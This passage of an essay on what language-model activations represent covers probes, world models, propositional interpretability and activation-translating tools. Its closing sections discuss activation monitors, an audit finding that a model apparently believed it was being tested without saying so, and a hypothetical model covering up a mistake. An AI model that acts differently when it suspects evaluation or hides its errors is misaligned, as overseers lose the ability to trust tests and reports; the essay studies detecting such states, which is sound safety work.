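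The test for use is harder, because nobody knows how the later layers read the property. Harding uses probes to stand in for the ways they might read it, and suggests considering only probes that are linear and no larger than necessary. The researcher then changes the activation so that every plausible probe's predictions of number become less certain, while the predictions of probes for other properties barely change. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse.

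Suppose an activation has coordinates (x, y), a probe for number reads x, and a probe for tense reads x + y. At (2, 1), the probes read 2 and 3. Setting x to zero gives (0, 1), which removes the information about number but also lowers the tense reading to 1. Moving to (0, 3) instead removes the information about number and keeps the tense reading at 3. If both probes read the same direction, no change to the activation can alter one reading without altering the other. Harding suggests looking for inputs on which one property varies without the other. Where researchers can't separate the properties, she allows that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

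Removing information from the activations also has to make the output worse in the expected way. Suppose a model completing "The man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about number moves both to 50%, the model was using that information to choose the verb. If the model switches to "was" instead, the removal has probably disturbed something else, such as tense.

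Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case involving BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing anything else. If the researcher is right, BERT should now give the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

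This would be stronger evidence than anything in the monkeys' prefrontal recordings. Aoi and colleagues found that the decoded colour or motion was wrong on some error trials, but they couldn't correct the activity to see whether the monkey would then choose the right target.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions similar to the first two but drops the third, arguing that even a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success within a particular task. For example, a clock that is an hour fast always shows the wrong time but can still be used to time an egg. Error therefore doesn't explain failure on its own. This objection is sound, but the clock can be wrong only because there is a time it is supposed to show. A theory of content still has to account for that standard, whether or not researchers include it in their tests.

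### Defining a world model

Some researchers describe what they find inside a network as a "world model", often without agreeing on what the phrase means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", offer a definition that researchers can test. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into input data, f₁ the computation up to some layer, and g a readout from that layer. The layer contains a world model if

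g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ is a simplified description of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, w is the state of the living room, α is the camera, and φ gives the robot's state on a floor plan. The equation holds if we can read the robot's place on the plan from the network's activations.

Without restrictions, the definition would be trivial, because we could take any g and define φ as whatever g returns. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to be simple. Usually g is linear, and φ is something a person can understand. They also don't think good performance alone shows that a program has a model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the list of moves in a table, and they don't think it would be useful to call that a model of the game.

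A further condition concerns whether the model was already present in the input. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the data. Suppose the input is two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1, and φ is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear function of a and b gives φ. But if a hidden layer also computes ab, which is 1 only when both are 1, then

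φ = a + b − 2ab,

so a linear readout from that layer works. The name "learned" is a little generous, since a wide enough layer with random weights would usually allow such a readout too. Researchers still need to compare the network with an untrained one.

Whether a network meets the condition depends on what we count as the data. Li and colleagues point out that a table of how often words occur together already contains rough linear models of geography and society. The circle of months comes from such a table, so a network given the table as input wouldn't have learned the circle in their sense. But a language model receives text and has to extract those regularities itself.

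A well-known test uses Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's tiles. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves, then used probes to decode which tiles were on which squares. When they changed the activations to encode a white tile on a square instead of a black one, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses this network to connect probes with philosophical theories of information. It argues that if representing something means carrying information about it, language models face no special barrier to representing the world.

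A decoded board can still be described in more than one way. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well on this network when the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Let c be +1 for a black tile and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The tile belongs to the player about to move when cp is +1. We can recover the colour by multiplying cp by p, but not by taking a weighted sum of cp and p.

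Li and colleagues' restriction to linear readouts therefore favours "mine" over "black". The task does too, because whether a move is legal depends on which tiles belong to the player making it, and the rules are the same for both colours. If the network's function is to predict legal moves, ownership explains its success more directly than colour does.

### Features, vehicles and propositions

Researchers who study the insides of networks usually call the things they find "features". The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes an influential 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues in which the word refers both to parts of the network ("features are connected by weights") and to parts of dogs ("dog related features, including heads").

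*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends separating a representation's vehicle from its content. Researchers who report that an image classifier "has a dog feature" may have found a direction in its activations that responds to pictures of dogs, without showing whether that direction represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. Locating the direction more precisely wouldn't settle this. They would need to test the direction on pictures of hairless dogs and fluffy cushions, and find out what the network uses it for.

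Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network are vehicles. A sparse autoencoder returns more or fewer directions depending on the settings researchers choose, and many take this to mean that they haven't yet found the true set. Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single true set, since biologists explain an organism at several levels without treating one of them as the real one. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that even individual units, which much of the field had given up on, can be described concisely and behave predictably. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, allows that one network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. These positions are compatible with realism about vehicles, but they make it harder to defend any one list of directions as complete.

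Even a complete list of a model's concepts would leave out much of what people want to know about it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should look for propositions and the system's attitudes to them. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system might also represent an earthquake because it believes one has happened or because its goal is to cause one. Chalmers uses "belief" and "goal" broadly enough that even a thermostat can have something like them.

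A sum of concept directions can't capture who did what. Take the sentences "Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France" and "Greg lives in France and Anna lives in Italy". If the activation were simply

Greg + Anna + Italy + France,

it would be the same for both. The model needs some way to bind each person to a country. As Chalmers explains, Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that the vectors for a person and the matching country share their values in a separate subspace. Later work used this to decode whole propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method still requires researchers to train probes for names and countries in advance, so it can't reveal a proposition that nobody thought to look for.

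Chalmers' long-term goal is a "thought logger" that would list a system's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. To decide what belongs on the list, he uses two kinds of principles common to most philosophical theories of content. Information principles base a state's content on what causes it, while use principles base it on what the state does. He thinks information works better for perception and use works better for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, though use often doesn't fully determine the content.

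An experiment on editing facts shows why the way a network uses an activation may not be enough to fix the activation's content. Researchers found a middle layer of a language model that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they modified it to make the model answer "Rome", the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would probably make both completions, so it is doubtful that the edit gave the model that belief.

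### What a language model's task is

Shea ties content to the relations a system uses to perform a function that learning or selection has stabilised. His account is fairly easy to apply to a network that sorts mines from rocks, since its designers trained it for that one task and use it for nothing else. It is harder to apply to a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, then tune it to give answers that people or automatic tests score highly, and customers use it for purposes the developers may never have considered.

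Harding notes that these stages use different objectives, and that it is unclear whether picking up a task from examples in a prompt counts as learning in the relevant sense. Developers also abandon less successful models, which is a kind of selection. She avoids the problem by letting the researcher specify the task, so her tests give an activation's content relative to that task.

The choice of what fixes content can change the result. Li and colleagues discuss a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units was an excellent indicator of whether a review was positive or negative. Suppose such a unit is strongly active for 100 favourably worded reviews. Eighty of the writers are pleased with what they bought. The other 20 are being sarcastic, as in "Wonderful, another kettle that leaks", and will continue in the same tone.

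If the network's function is to predict the next words, the unit's activity is correct for all 100 reviews, and lowering it for the 20 sarcastic ones would make the predictions worse. If a company instead uses the same unit to find satisfied customers, its activity is correct for only 80, and lowering it for the other 20 would make the results better. By Harding's test, the unit misrepresents 20 reviews under the second function and none under the first. The same activity represents the tone of the text under the first function and the writer's feelings under the second.

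On an account like Shea's, training on prediction alone seems to favour contents about text, because the direct explanation of a successful prediction is that the next words were as predicted. A writer's mood affects what comes next, so a larger model probably does encode sarcasm, and someone might object that a good predictor therefore has to represent feelings. But the mood helps prediction only because it affects the words, much as the black dot on the floor helped the rat only because it marked the right location.

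Tuning may change this. According to Harding, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that tuning encourages models to perform tasks that involve the world, such as giving true answers. If developers reward a model for answering date questions correctly, the calendar helps to explain its success, and a position on the model's circle of months can represent the month itself. The argument is weaker when people score the answers, because they may reward ones that only *look* true. The raters' beliefs might then explain the model's success.

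Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats the whole language model as a scientific model, like a model of the climate. He argues that it directly represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed, not the world. This could be true of the whole model even if some activations inside it represent months or places, just as a novel can contain an accurate street map.

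Some content may stay the same across tasks. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, distinguishes mathematical content, which comes from the function a system computes, from cognitive content, such as edges or faces. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama uses the same 28 units to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. If the sum is 14, that number is the mathematical content whether the question makes the answer February or two o'clock. Egan's distinction works well here because researchers could identify the sum without deciding whether the model's function is to predict text or to answer questions.

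Shea counts both training and a designer's intentions as sources of function, so facts about a network's history restrict the choice of task. The content in the kettle reviews therefore doesn't exist only in the mind of whoever picks the task, even though it changes. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea also argues that a network can develop new representations without building them out of ones it already has, so a network that starts with random weights can acquire its first contents through training. Language models pose a difficulty because they have several histories of this kind, which may favour different contents for the same activation.

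### What better access to a network provides

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from them. He didn't consider this a real-life task, because nobody could have that much information about a brain. Chalmers points out that researchers come close to having that much information about an AI system.

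Mante and colleagues had to combine prefrontal units from dozens of sessions, and each monkey was in a slightly different state every time it saw the same dots. A researcher with a language model can record every activation for one sentence, run the sentence again with one number inside the network changed, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. The researcher can also retrain the network from a new random start. Developers can in principle keep all the training data and every score the network received, which would let them study the history that matters on Shea's account in more detail than anyone could for an animal.

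Harding is right, however, that knowing everything about the vehicles does not tell us their content. Researchers can write down exactly how later layers transform an activation without learning whether those layers are processing tense, number or something people have no word for. Content is in one respect easier to establish in an animal. When a rat turns the wrong way and fails to find food, its location explains the failure. A language model's activations usually connect with places and events through text that other people wrote, and it may be hard to say which of these connections explains a successful answer.

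### Translating activations into text

The closest thing to Chalmers' thought logger so far is the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation into an English description, and the other to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Unlike with probes, researchers don't have to choose the possible descriptions in advance.

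Rebuilding an activation accurately doesn't show that the description is true. Let t(h) be the description of activation h, and let r turn a description back into an activation. Now apply any reversible code π to the descriptions, such as exchanging the words "Monday" and "Tuesday", and have the second copy undo it. The rebuilt activation is the same as before:

r(π⁻¹(π(t(h)))) = r(t(h)).

The reward would therefore be the same even though the descriptions now name the wrong day. Both copies start out as ordinary language models, so they will probably keep using most words in the usual way, but this part of the training doesn't require it.

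Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three of Anthropic's Claude language models. For example, the descriptions revealed a user's occupation when the context implied it. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, even though it hadn't said so. The researchers also checked their case studies in other ways, including by varying the prompts, and these checks are much better evidence of faithfulness than accurate reconstruction is.

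Another tool, the Jacobian lens, depends more directly on how the network uses an activation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The lens averages many such tables to find which words an activation in a middle layer tends to promote later on. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version reveals intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably and filters out spurious words, though the filtering requires some independent way to tell which words are spurious.

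In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety sooner, and puts more effort into monitoring what happens inside models. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

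A monitor that translates activations into text can be useful even if the text isn't literally true. If the phrase "hiding the error" reliably appears before a model covers up a mistake, engineers can use it as a warning without deciding what the activation represents. Lindsey also wants to use interpretability to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful. For that, the translation must correctly describe the model's state at that moment, and perhaps whether the state was a belief or a goal.

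Harding's conditions suggest how to check a description such as "the model believes this is a test". The description should appear in new conversations that resemble tests and not in ordinary ones. Researchers could then change it to "the model believes this is an ordinary user", convert both versions back into activations, subtract the original version's activation from the edited one's, and add the result to the model's own activation. If the descriptions translate the activations correctly, the model should start behaving as it does with ordinary users and still process the rest of the conversation as before. The same change should also correct the model's behaviour in some cases where it treats an ordinary user as a tester.

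To support the word "believes", the researchers would also need conversations in which a user only asks how companies test AI models. The concept of a test would be active there too, but the model would have no reason to act as if it were being tested. If the tool gave the same description for those conversations, it would be detecting the topic rather than a belief.
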